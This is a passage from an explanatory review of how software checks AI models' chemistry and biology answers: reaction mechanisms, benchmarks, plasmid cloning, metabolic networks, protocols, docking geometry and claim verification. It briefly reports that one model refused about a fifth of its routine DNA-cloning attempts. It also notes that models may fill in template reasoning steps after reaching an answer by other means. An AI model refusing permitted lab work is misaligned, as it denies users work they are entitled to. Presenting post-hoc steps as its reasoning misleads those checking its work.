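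Each atom's electron count can be checked by calculating its formal charge, q = v − n − B, where v is the number of outer electrons in the neutral atom, n is the number of unshared electrons it holds in the molecule, and B is its number of bonds. Nitrogen has five outer electrons. In ammonia it has two unshared electrons and three bonds, so q = 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. In methylammonium it has no unshared electrons and four bonds, so q = 5 − 0 − 4 = +1. Bromine's formal charge changes from 7 − 6 − 1 = 0 to 7 − 8 − 0 = −1. Before and after the reaction, carbon has four bonds and no charge, and the total charge is zero.

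If a model leaves out the arrow that breaks the carbon–bromine bond, the carbon ends up with five bonds and a formal charge of 4 − 0 − 5 = −1, which cancels the +1 on nitrogen. Atoms, electrons and total charge all still balance, so a check of totals would pass this impossible step. Counting the electrons around the carbon reveals the error, because n + 2B is ten and carbon has room for only eight.

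Shao and colleagues' software rejects the incomplete step with the message "Actions do not match SN2 combination rule" and leaves the molecules unchanged. SN2 is a substitution in which the new bond forms as the old one breaks. The software compares the arrows with the type of step the model declared, and its message shows which step needs repair. The model can then restore the missing arrow and run the step again.

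### Conserving atoms and electrons by construction

FlowER, the reaction model that cannot lose or invent an atom, represents molecules as a bond–electron matrix, a format that the chemist Ivar Ugi championed in the 1970s. The matrix has a row and a column for each atom. Entries on the diagonal give an atom's unshared electrons, and the other entries give the number of bonds between two atoms. A reaction step is the difference between the matrices before and after it. For ammonia and methyl bromide, leaving out the hydrogens, whose bonds don't change, the difference is:

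| | N | C | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Br | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Each bond appears twice in the matrix, once for each of its two electrons, so the entries add up to the total number of electrons. If a step conserves electrons, the changes to the entries must add up to zero, as they do here.

FlowER learns to predict these changes. It starts from the reactants' matrix with random noise added and adjusts the entries in small steps until they describe a product. The noise and the predicted changes both sum to zero, and the final rounding to whole numbers preserves the total. Because of the noise, repeated runs can give different products, which Joung and colleagues rank by how often they appear.

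Changes that add up to zero can still produce malformed molecules, as in the substitution with the missing arrow, where the changes are −2, +1 and +1. FlowER has to learn from its training data how many bonds each atom can hold, so a few of its predictions contain atoms with too many bonds. An optional clean-up step that applies these limits raises the share of readable structures by a few percentage points.

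Exact conservation also allows energies to be compared along a pathway, which is meaningful only between states that contain the same atoms. In one example, FlowER proposed a ten-step route to two pyrazoles, ring-shaped molecules that, according to patents, form together in a ratio of 8 to 2. Quantum-chemical calculations on the intermediates favoured the more abundant product. Graph2SMILES, the program that writes products as text, also reached one of the two pyrazoles, but its pathway did not conserve atoms, so the same calculation was impossible. The conclusion that the favoured product also forms faster relies on a rule of thumb relating reaction speed to energy differences.

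### A model that can only move electrons

In *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025) enforce the conservation laws in software outside the model. Their models output only arrows, and a program applies the arrows to the current molecules to work out the result. Because the model never writes the product of a step, it cannot add or drop an atom.

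MechSMILES is the notation for these moves. It combines a SMILES string, with the relevant atoms numbered, and three kinds of arrow. In an attack, an atom's unshared electron pair forms a bond to another atom. In an ionization, a bond breaks and one of its atoms keeps both electrons. In a bond attack, the electron pair in an existing bond forms a new bond to a third atom. The reaction of ammonia with methyl bromide is one attack plus one ionization.

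In the hardest test, the models were given the available substances and the main product, but not their amounts or the by-products, and had to find the whole mechanism. The best model recovered the recorded mechanism for 93.2% of reactions in FlowER's test set and 73.3% in another collection drawn from patents. A search that kept three candidate pathways open at a time raised these figures to 97.6% and 86.5%.

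A legal move may still make no chemical sense. In a simple reduction with borohydride, more than 1,000 arrow moves were legal from the starting state, but only a small subset were chemically meaningful and even fewer led towards the product. The model therefore has to supply almost all of the chemical judgment.

A search for a mechanism can also test reactions that other software proposes. Neukomm and colleagues tried this on a multistep synthesis from a benchmark of patent routes, and their model found a mechanism for every step but one. The patent used a non-standard name for one compound, which probably misled the program that converts names into structures. With the structure corrected, the model readily found a simple mechanism for that step.

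But a failed search doesn't prove that a reaction is impossible. Before extra training, one of the models solved none of five test reactions in which ozone splits a carbon–carbon double bond, and only one of eight Suzuki couplings, which use palladium to join two carbon fragments. Both kinds of reaction are well established, so a filter based on that model would probably have raised many false alarms. Training on 40 more examples of each kind raised the scores to three of five and four of eight. The software also covers only steps in which electrons move in pairs, which excludes radical reactions. Every substance that contributes atoms or charge must be included from the start, so a sound proposal that omits the acid it needs can fail.

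### Replaying a mechanism

Unified Mechanism Representation (UMR), which appeared in November 2026, covers ordinary substitutions and additions as well as radical reactions, reactions at metal atoms, and ring-forming reactions in which several electron pairs move at once. Every atom keeps the same number throughout. The model groups the arrows for electron movements that must happen together into an event. A program called the executor checks that electrons are available where the arrows start, applies all the arrows at once, and then checks the bonds, charges and materials in the result.

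The executor returns either the new structure or an error message. After an error, the model can go back to the last accepted structure and revise only the faulty event, or return to an earlier structure and try another branch. Once the model submits a pathway, the software replays it from the beginning.

The design borrows from Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if other proofs exist. But a reaction mechanism is a claim about what happens in a flask, and several pathways can account for every electron even when only one predominates.

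Shao and colleagues wrote UMR programs for the reactions in two textbooks of named reactions. The 528 entries correspond to 321 distinct programs, all of which replayed correctly. This is good evidence that the language can express a wide range of chemistry, but weaker evidence that the executor would reject bad mechanisms, since the programs were meant to be right. UMR has electron-counting rules for 67 elements. If a model doesn't specify the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, UMR records it as unknown.

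### The test on 319 problems

Shao and colleagues used FukuyamaBench to test whether the tool helps a model find mechanisms. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark, which is based on a Japanese workbook on organic mechanisms. It has 78 introductory problems, 131 at graduate level and 110 from research laboratories.

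The workbook's answers are drawings, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro converted into text. It did this correctly for 63 of the introductory problems, 76 of the graduate ones and only 34 of the research ones. Chemists reviewed and corrected the text, and RDKit confirmed that each step conserved atoms and electrons. The reference answers to the research problems therefore depend heavily on the chemists' corrections.

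Chemists often skip obvious steps when they write a mechanism, so the benchmark compares only certain intermediates, called checkpoints. These mainly mark where bonds between heavy atoms form or break, or where one type of compound turns into another. Routine hydrogen ion transfers don't count separately. A pathway matches if it contains every checkpoint in the right order.

Dang and colleagues' results show how much knowing the product helps. When given the product, Gemini 3 Pro matched 44.9% of the introductory problems, 20.6% of the graduate ones and 4.5% of the research ones. When it also had to predict the product, it matched 22.3%, 7.8% and 1.0%. FlowER recovers most pathways in its own test set of patent reactions, but when it had to predict the product in Dang and colleagues' tests, it matched only 5.1% of the introductory problems and none of the research ones.

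Shao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the starting materials, conditions and product of each problem, and allowed one attempt per method. Without UMR, the model listed the intermediates as SMILES strings. With UMR, it built the pathway event by event and could respond to error messages. The last two columns below count the problems it matched only with UMR and those it matched only without UMR.

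| Problem set | Problems | Matched without UMR | Matched with UMR | Only with UMR | Only without UMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 78 | 23 | 37 | 21 | 7 |
| Graduate | 131 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Research | 110 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 319 | 62 | 83 | 50 | 29 |

The overall rate rose from 19.4% to 26.0%, with the model gaining 50 problems and losing 29. If the tool made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But most of it comes from the introductory set. On the other two sets together, the model gained 29 problems and lost 22, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

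The losses are partly due to runs that ended without a confirmed answer. In 13 runs with UMR, the model submitted no pathway or the software could not confirm that it had submitted one, and these runs counted as failures. The model had solved two of those 13 problems without the tool.

With UMR, total use rose from about 1.2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, to about 83.6 million, including text that the system had stored and reused. The median problem took 3,675 tokens without UMR and 212,653 with it, and each additional match took nearly four million extra tokens on average. Both methods had the same usage limits, but the model with UMR used far more of what it was allowed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the checking from that of the extra work. On the introductory problems, GPT-6.2 Astra with UMR matched 47.4%, only slightly more than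 the 44.9% that the older Gemini 3 Pro matched without any such tool, although the two studies sampled answers differently.

Research problem C035 shows how the tool can help. Without UMR, the model's answer described an elimination step that formed a double bond between two carbon atoms, but its SMILES string had a single bond there. As written, the string describes a molecule with two unpaired electrons. With UMR, the executor derived the structure from the arrows and included the double bond.

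In a ring-forming step later in the same problem, the model assigned an oxygen atom to a role that UMR reserved for carbon. The executor rejected the event and named the atom in its error message. The model then resubmitted the same three electron movements as a more general type of event that allows oxygen. The chemistry was sound but the declared event type was too narrow, so an error message doesn't always mean that the proposed electron movements are wrong.

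In the official scoring of C035, the answer without UMR matched none of the three checkpoints and the answer with UMR matched all three. The checkpoints all come before the ring-forming step, so the repair didn't affect the score. The answer without UMR also listed an unreacted starting material among the products of earlier steps, which interfered with the matching. UMR exports the products of each step in a consistent form, so some of its gain may come from tidier answers.

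### Lawful pathways that do not match

The model submitted 306 pathways with UMR, containing 1,993 events, and all replayed without an error. Only 83 pathways matched the reference. The other 223 each missed at least one checkpoint, although they were complete sequences of permitted electron movements.

The perfect replay rate is unsurprising, because the executor had already rejected rule-breaking events while the model was building the pathway. The replay therefore can't help separate the 83 from the 223.

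A mechanism for the reaction of methyl bromide with ammonia can be wrong even if every step balances and the product is correct. For example, a model might propose that the carbon–bromine bond breaks before the ammonia arrives, leaving CH₃⁺, which the ammonia then attacks. The carbon in CH₃⁺ has three bonds and no unshared electrons, so its formal charge is 4 − 0 − 3 = +1. Software has to allow such ions because some reactions do go through them.

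Chemists reject this pathway for methyl bromide because CH₃⁺ is far too unstable to form under ordinary conditions. They can also test it by doubling the concentration of ammonia and measuring the reaction rate. The rate should hardly change if the carbon–bromine bond breaks first in a slow step, but it should double if ammonia takes part in the slow step. A bulkier molecule such as tert-butyl bromide forms a much more stable ion, and the same pathway is often correct for it, so a rule that always excluded the pathway would reject correct answers.

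Many of the 223 pathways may be wrong in this way. UMR doesn't determine which part of a molecule reacts, from which side a reagent approaches, or which of several possible steps is fastest. Shao and colleagues describe selectivity as a separate question from whether the structures connect, and plan to use language models to rank the lawful candidates. The scorer also allows some variation, since it ignores extra steps and accepts alternatives that the benchmark lists. In 27 problems, the model matched the reference without UMR but submitted a different lawful pathway with it, which suggests that its choice among pathways was partly luck.

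Other pathways may be defensible even though the reference doesn't list them. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give too little credit to plausible pathways. The references come from a workbook, and a workbook mechanism is usually the experts' best account of the evidence, with some intermediates that may never have been observed. Two chemists might disagree about whether two bonds form together or one after the other, yet a pathway that differs from the reference at one such checkpoint fails just like one that goes wrong at the start. On graduate problem B116, for example, the model with UMR matched six of seven checkpoints and received no credit for a complete pathway.

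The scores can't show how common each case is. The model's success rate could be anywhere from 26%, if every unmatched pathway is wrong, to 96%, if every one is acceptable. For the introductory problems, the true rate is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because standard textbook reactions usually have one accepted mechanism. For the research problems, it is much harder to guess. Chemists could narrow the range by grading a sample of the 223 unmatched pathways without seeing the reference, and they could use rate measurements or isotope labels to decide between pathways in disputed cases.

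### Checking the steps of other chemical tasks

*From Answers to States*, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), extended step-by-step checking to other kinds of chemical reasoning. Its benchmark, ChemCoTBench-V2 (June 2026), has 5,620 items on understanding, editing and improving molecules and on predicting reactions. *Beyond Chemical QA*, by Li, Cao and colleagues, introduced an earlier version that broke problems into small chemical operations but mainly scored the final answers. Dang and colleagues found many incorrect SMILES strings in that version, including one with an extra hydrogen on a phosphorus atom.

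In the new version, a model must fill in a fixed template of steps. For example, to count rings of a given type, it writes a search pattern for the ring, the total number of rings in the molecule, the matches, the number it accepts, the number it rejects and the answer. The benchmark then separately scores whether the final answer is right, whether the model followed the format, and whether the individual steps are correct.

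The step checks come in two types. Type-I checks need no worked solution. For example, RDKit can recount the rings, and a program can confirm that the accepted and rejected rings add up to the total. Type-II checks compare the steps with a stored reference solution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given the correct answers and wrote candidate reference solutions. Guo and colleagues kept those that passed the automatic checks and inspected conflicts by hand. Three chemists then judged a sample of 300 solutions. The software agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, close to the 90.1% agreement among the chemists. Disagreements were concentrated in tasks with several reasonable routes to an answer, as expected from the FukuyamaBench results.

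The eight models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, followed the format almost perfectly but often failed the step checks. In one task, models decide whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 90.7% of the time, but all its steps passed the Type-I checks in only 23.3% of cases and the Type-II checks in 23.0%.

This gap shows that GPT-5.2 could not reliably carry out the prescribed procedure. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's answers rested on bad chemistry, because the template requires each molecule to be written in the standard SMILES form that RDKit produces. A chemist could correctly decide that two strings describe the same molecule without being able to produce that form.

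Some of the Type-II results suggest a problem with the checks themselves. When models had to predict the product of the next step in a mechanism, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 55% of the time and passed the Type-I checks 55% of the time, yet no answer from any of the eight models passed all the Type-II checks. A defect in the reference or in the matching is at least as likely to explain this as bad reasoning by every model.

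On one task, the models passed the lawfulness checks but did little better than guessing. They had to rank three sets of conditions for a reaction by expected yield. On average, 99.4% of their answers passed these Type-I checks, which mostly test whether the ranking is complete and self-consistent. Only 11.6% agreed with the reference at every step, and the models' accuracy on the final answer was between 33% and 38%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

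The models also did much worse when they had to meet two goals at once. When asked to change a molecule to improve one physical or drug-related property, such as solubility, they succeeded 83.5% of the time on average. For a single biological target, they succeeded 45.2% of the time. With two goals, the success rate fell to 9.8% for pairs of physical properties and 6.1% for pairs that included a biological target. Some pairs are hard to satisfy together because, for example, a change that makes a molecule more soluble in water tends to make it less soluble in fat.

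Guo and colleagues add that the models still met each goal separately about 71% of the time. That figure and the joint score can't both be based on the same molecules and the same standard of success, because two goals that are each met 71% of the time must be met together at least 42% of the time. The joint score presumably uses a stricter standard, which would make the drop look larger than it is.

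ChemCoTBench-V2 checks what a model writes in the template, not the reasoning behind its answer. A model may reach its answer some other way and fill in the steps afterwards, or reason well and fill in a field badly. The template can also change the performance being measured. When Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the template instead of a direct question, its average success at improving molecules rose from 15.9% to 31.5%. The step scores therefore describe how a model performs when given the template. A chemist who asks the same model an ordinary question gets a free-form explanation that these checks don't cover.

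## What can be checked by rule in biology?

Cells obey conservation laws, so mass balance and energy checks apply to any reaction inside them. But most biological claims are about other things, such as which stretch of DNA encodes a protein, whether a cell can live without a gene, or what happens when a student follows a written laboratory procedure. Evolution has left exceptions nearly everywhere in these areas. Even the genetic code, which cells use to turn DNA into protein, varies. The DNA letters TGA mean "stop" in most human genes, but they stand for the amino acid tryptophan in mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments, which have a few genes of their own. Software can still check biological claims that can be reduced to strings of letters, arithmetic or geometry.

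### Sequences and the genetic code

DNA has two strands of letters running in opposite directions, with A always facing T and C facing G, so a program can work out one strand from the other. For the invented gene ATGGCCAAATAA, the opposite strand, read in its own direction, is TTATTTGGCCAT. A model that pairs the letters correctly but does not reverse them writes TACCGGTTTATT. Researchers order short pieces of DNA, called primers, that stick to a chosen spot, and a primer with the unreversed sequence would not stick there.

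Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, called codons. ATG GCC AAA TAA gives the amino acids methionine, alanine and lysine, followed by a stop signal. If a model drops one C, the groups become ATG GCA AAT AA, so the third amino acid changes and the stop signal disappears. Biologists call this a shift in the reading frame. It happens whenever the number of letters added or removed is not a multiple of three. A program can check a plan to join two genes for this error by translating the joined sequence.

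Many DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Alanine has four codons, lysine two and the stop signal three, so 24 sequences encode this tiny protein. A program that compared the model's DNA letter by letter with a single reference sequence would reject the other 23 correct answers, so the program should translate the model's sequence and compare the proteins. The genetic code doesn't show which of the 24 a given cell would use most efficiently.

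LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from 2024, tested skills like these with multiple-choice questions and printed the DNA sequences in the question. Models now score close to the maximum on several parts of it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with more than 1,900 harder tasks, including 400 sequence questions made from 20 templates with 20 versions each. When a question has many valid answers, a program tests the one the model proposes. For a pair of primers, it simulates PCR, the reaction that copies the DNA between them, and checks the copy.

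Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. Part of the drop comes from the format, since models now had to write their answers and often find or open the data themselves. On the sequence questions, models did worst when they had to pick out or change a specific part of a long sequence, as in primer design. They did better on overall properties, such as how repetitive a sequence is. Tools, probably code execution, raised the scores and narrowed the gaps between models, but all the models did very badly when they had to fetch the sequence from a database. Laurent and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have overtaken.

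### Building a plasmid in software

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry a gene into bacteria or other cells. To insert a gene, a researcher may cut the ring with an enzyme such as EcoRI, which recognises the sequence GAATTC and leaves a single-stranded AATT tail on each end. If EcoRI also cut both ends of the gene, all the tails match, so the gene can go in backwards or the ring can close without it. A program that tracks the DNA sequence finds both unwanted products. Using a second enzyme at one end prevents them.

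The program then compares the result with the intended plasmid. Because the plasmid is circular, its sequence can start at any letter of either strand, so a plasmid of 5,400 letters can be written in 10,800 correct ways.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulator to grade models on 50 tasks taken from scientists' laboratory notebooks. A model received a request, the sequences of up to eight starting plasmids and notes on the materials, and wrote a protocol in a formal language with 42 operations. The protocol could take any valid route, and it passed if it ran without an error and ended with one isolated product that matched a hidden target sequence. Each system had ten attempts per task.

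| System | Attempts passed | Tasks solved at least once (of 50) | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15.6% | 30 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.2% | 21 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.2% | 17 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.4% | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 8 | 0 |

Of the roughly 3,450 failed attempts, about 70% failed first on primer design, and under 1% failed because the final sequence was wrong. The simulator stops at the first error, so some of the others may have had wrong sequences too. Many of the rejected primers matched their targets but couldn't work as a pair. A common classroom formula estimates the temperature at which a short primer separates from its target by adding 2 °C for each A or T and 4 °C for each G or C. The formula gives 54 °C for an 18-letter primer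 with nine Gs and Cs and 76 °C for a 24-letter primer with 14, so each could work alone, but no single temperature suits both.

Some errors can't be detected from the DNA sequence alone. The enzyme XbaI cuts at TCTAGA, but if the next two letters are TC, many laboratory strains of *E. coli* attach a small chemical tag there that blocks the enzyme. Whether the cut works depends on which strain grew the plasmid. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues gave their simulator rules for these tags, which were the main difficulty in 11 of the 50 tasks.

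A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts, and these counted as failures. It passed about 19% of the rest, the same rate as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Metabolism that makes something from nothing

A cell's metabolism is a network of reactions that biologists can check as a whole. They write a matrix S, with a row for each substance inside the cell and a column for each reaction, and a list v of the reactions' rates. If the amount of each substance stays constant, Sv = 0. This equation resembles the one for balancing a reaction, but v contains rates instead of coefficients.

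Take an invented network in which a cell takes in substance A (rate v₁), turns it into B (v₂) and exports B as its product (v₃). For A, the condition is v₁ − v₂ = 0, and for B it is v₂ − v₃ = 0. The product therefore leaves exactly as fast as A comes in. Now suppose a model adds a recycling reaction, B → 2 A (v₄):

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

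With the intake closed (v₁ = 0), the rates v₂ = 2, v₃ = 1 and v₄ = 1 still satisfy both rows. Two units of A become two of B. One B leaves as product and the other turns back into two units of A, so the cycle can run indefinitely with no input. The faulty network satisfies the steady-state condition, so that condition alone doesn't reveal the error. A program can detect it by closing every intake and finding that the network can still make product.

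Counting atoms in each reaction would also catch this error, since A → B and B → 2 A can't both balance. But a network can create energy from nothing even when every atom balances. For example, one enzyme uses ATP to attach a phosphate group to glucose, and another uses water to remove it. If a model lists both reactions as reversible, the network can run both backwards and make ATP from ADP and free phosphate with no source of energy. Allowing the second reaction only in the direction that removes phosphate prevents this.

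Biologists also use these networks to predict whether a cell needs a particular gene. They set the rate of the gene's reaction to zero and compute whether the cell can still make what it needs. In the invented network, losing the A → B enzyme stops production completely. A cell type with a second enzyme for the same step may not be affected by the loss, so the prediction depends on an accurate list of that cell type's enzymes.

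### Protocols

Much of a protocol is arithmetic. Adding water doesn't change the amount of a dissolved substance, so C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, where C is concentration and V is volume. Making 500 millilitres of 0.15-molar salt solution from a 5-molar stock takes 0.15 × 500 / 5 = 15 millilitres of stock, plus enough water to reach 500 millilitres. A program can recompute the volume of stock, but the formula can't be used to check whether 0.15 molar is the right concentration for the cells.

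Small errors can compound when a step is repeated. To count bacteria, students dilute a culture tenfold six times, each time adding 1 millilitre to 9 millilitres of liquid, then spread some on a plate and count the colonies. If a model writes "add 1 millilitre to 10", each step dilutes elevenfold, and the final dilution is 1.77 million-fold instead of a million-fold. A student who follows these instructions and multiplies by a million will underestimate the number of bacteria by 44%.

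A rule can also check that the volumes in a recipe add up to the stated total. A 50-microlitre PCR might contain 25 microlitres of double-strength enzyme mix, 2.5 of each of the two primers, 1 of DNA and 19 of water. If a model writes 24 for the water, the total is 55 and the enzyme mix ends up about 9% too weak.

The order of steps is harder to check. When students extract DNA from fruit, they add cold alcohol to make the DNA clump, spin the tube to settle the clumps at the bottom, and pour off the liquid. If a model puts the pouring before the spinning, much of the DNA is lost. Software can catch this error if the protocol lists what each step requires and what it produces, but ordinary protocols are free text and omit most of this information.

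Researchers therefore plant errors in protocols and ask models to find them. In *LABBench2*, experts changed a protocol in a way that would certainly ruin the experiment, such as altering the incubation temperature, then described the bad result and asked for the cause. *LabCompiler* (2026) has 2,000 protocols with one planted defect each, divided equally among replaced reagents or settings, deleted steps, contradictions between steps, and ambiguous instructions. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so *LabCompiler* also includes faulty protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, with corrections by experts.

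General-purpose models tend to raise many false alarms on such tests. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, used 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. GPT-6 Luna found 57% of the faulty steps, but only 41% of the steps it flagged were faulty. It flagged 43% of the sound protocols, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 50%. Neither is its maker's strongest model. A small model that Shao, Ling and colleagues trained for this task found 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were faulty. It flagged 9% of the sound protocols. The errors in its training data came from the same process as the test errors, so it would probably do less well on real mistakes. It is also a language model, so its verdicts are predictions rather than the outcome of a rule.

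Comparing a protocol with a trusted version can't replace this judgment, because, as with recipes for ceramics, several different versions may work.

### Molecular shapes

Drug researchers predict how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. They usually count a prediction as correct if its atoms are on average within 2 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In *PoseBusters*, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) showed that predictions can meet this standard and still have impossible shapes, and they wrote software to detect them.

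The software checks that bond lengths and angles are within 25% of their normal ranges and that certain rings are flat to within 0.25 ångströms. Atoms of the ligand and the protein must be at least three quarters of the sum of their radii apart. Two carbon atoms, each with a radius of 1.7 ångströms, therefore clash if they are closer than 2.55 ångströms. Another test covers chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image. The two forms of the amino acid alanine have the same atoms, bonds and bond lengths, but human proteins contain only one of them. The software therefore needs the form the researcher asked for as an input.

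On 85 well-known protein–ligand pairs, the neural network DiffDock placed 72% of the ligands correctly, but only 47% when the shape also had to pass every test. For the older program Gold, the figure fell from 67% to 64%. On 308 newer pairs, DiffDock met both requirements for 12% of the ligands and Gold for 55%. These programs are now dated, but the tests are still used. *EasyDock 1.3*, a program that screens many molecules, uses them as a filter, which does not require a measured structure.

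Passing the tests is weak evidence that a predicted structure is correct, since Buttenschoen and colleagues chose thresholds that nearly all the measured structures in their test sets meet. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, studied four newer models, including AlphaFold3, that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. In the ATP-binding enzyme CDK2, they changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. When they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, every model still put ATP in the same place. When they filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine, two of the models left ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

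Masters and colleagues then ran physics simulations, in which ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% in the glycine version and never in the phenylalanine version. The models were therefore wrong about phenylalanine but less wrong about glycine than it looks. AlphaFold3 made the same kind of mistake on a set of 285 complexes. In more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly, it still placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its old position after the researchers disrupted the pocket.

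A likely cause is that these models look up related proteins before predicting. The search still finds the same relatives after a few amino acids are changed, so the model receives nearly the same information. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy closely follows how similar a complex is to the training data.

Geometric tests would catch the overlapping atoms but miss another error. Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With one such group, all four models left the molecule in roughly the same place, and none of the predictions had clashes or distorted bonds. In the simulations, the altered molecule never stayed bound.

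### Where the rules stop

Some claims depend on circumstances that nobody has written into a program. Drugs that block the protein BRAF shrink many skin cancers with a certain mutation, but on their own they do little for bowel cancers with the same mutation, because those cells have another way to keep the growth signal going. A model that recommended these drugs alone for both cancers would break no rule about sequences, reactions or shapes, and only experiments or clinical trials in bowel cancer would reveal the mistake.

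An experiment can also be useless even when all its parts are correct. Ribosomes, which build proteins, normally halt at a stop codon but sometimes continue past it. In one of 15 design tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning*, a scientist wants to know which reading frame they are in afterwards. The usual method is to place the gene for a light-producing enzyme after the stop codon in each of the three frames and see which version glows. Some ribosomes may instead stop and start again further along, so the experiment also needs a control in which an extra stop codon blocks the enzyme's frame. Of the 39 sets of plasmids that the models submitted, 38 had the reference and all three frames right, but none included the control. The grading program could check for it only because the benchmark's developers knew that the experiment needed it.

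A judge model also scored the written plans for ten of the design tasks. It rejected 34 of the 142 attempts that had passed the automatic checks, most often because the plan didn't show how to get from the supplied materials to the product.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 questions based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. A judge model scored the answers against a rubric. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models were better at drawing conclusions from results than at tasks that need an experienced scientist's judgment of the most likely cause or the best approach. No scientists took the test, so nobody knows what score an expert would get.

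Such advice needs an expert's review, as an example from chemical analysis shows. In liquid chromatography, a flowing liquid separates a mixture, and a mass spectrometer can then weigh the molecules that come out. Suppose an AI-generated method uses a phosphate buffer to keep the liquid's acidity steady. The concentrations may be right and the separation may work, but phosphate doesn't evaporate and leaves deposits in the mass spectrometer, so chemists normally use a salt such as ammonium formate. An expert would also consider whether the laboratory has the right equipment and what would happen if a beginner followed the advice. A poor flow rate may waste an afternoon, while phosphate can put a shared instrument out of use until someone cleans it. A programmer could add a rule against phosphate, but only after someone who knew about the problem pointed it out.

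## How is a claim checked against the published evidence?

Laboratories and clinics have already tested many claims that no program can check by rule, and published the results. A doctor who doubted an AI's advice to use BRAF drugs alone in bowel cancer, for example, could look up the trials. Software built on language models now automates this checking. It splits an answer into single claims, retrieves papers about each one, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and combines the verdicts.

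### From an answer to a verdict

The software first splits the answer into separate claims, because evidence often supports one half of a sentence and contradicts the other. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) define a scientific claim in *Fact or Fiction* as a statement about one aspect of one thing that a reader can verify from a single source. A sentence about how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air therefore contains two claims.

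A search then finds papers that may be relevant to each claim. Reading whole papers is slow, so the system in *DeepSciVerify* (2026) starts with the abstract of the cited paper and reads passages from the full text only if the abstract isn't enough. If a passage and the abstract differ, the system gives the passage more weight.

Next, a judge model reads the claim and the retrieved text. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), researchers told three small models to use only the supplied evidence and to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "greater than". *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) classifies a claim as unverifiable if the evidence doesn't address it and as refuted if the evidence contradicts any part of it.

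The software may have to combine verdicts from several papers on one claim, and then combine the verdicts on several claims in one answer. Even if each claim has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is entirely right only about 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

### A claim that depends on its conditions

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an experiment in which Kamal and colleagues activated a group of neurons that help to control body temperature in mice. Some of the mice lived at room temperature, about 22 °C, and their bodies cooled. Others lived at 36 °C, which kept them warm. Only the mice that cooled had significantly smaller brain injuries than the control group. The verdict on a claim about this experiment depends on which conditions the claim includes:

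| Claim | Verdict from this experiment |
|---|---|
| Activating these neurons reduces brain injury in mice that are free to cool. | Supported |
| Activating these neurons reduces brain injury in mice kept warm. | Contradicted |
| Activating these neurons reduces brain injury in mice. | Partly contradicted, so refuted under the rule in *Tracing the Cascade* |
| Activating these neurons reduces brain injury in people. | Silent |

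A lenient judge model might accept the third claim because some mice in the experiment were protected. But a researcher who relied on that claim could run a study on warm mice and find no protection.

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove a condition. Suppose an answer states that, in mice that cool, activating the neurons reduces brain injury and preserves movement. A program might turn the second half into "activating the neurons preserves movement", which the experiment contradicts for warm mice. The checker would then mark a correct answer wrong. To prevent this, the program has to copy the condition into every claim.

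### SciFact and PaperQA2

Wadden and colleagues created SciFact, an early benchmark for this task, with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Experts and trained students took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as claims, without seeing the cited abstract. Other annotators then read the abstract, chose a verdict and marked the sentences that justified it. When a second annotator independently labelled 232 of the claim-abstract pairs, agreement was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

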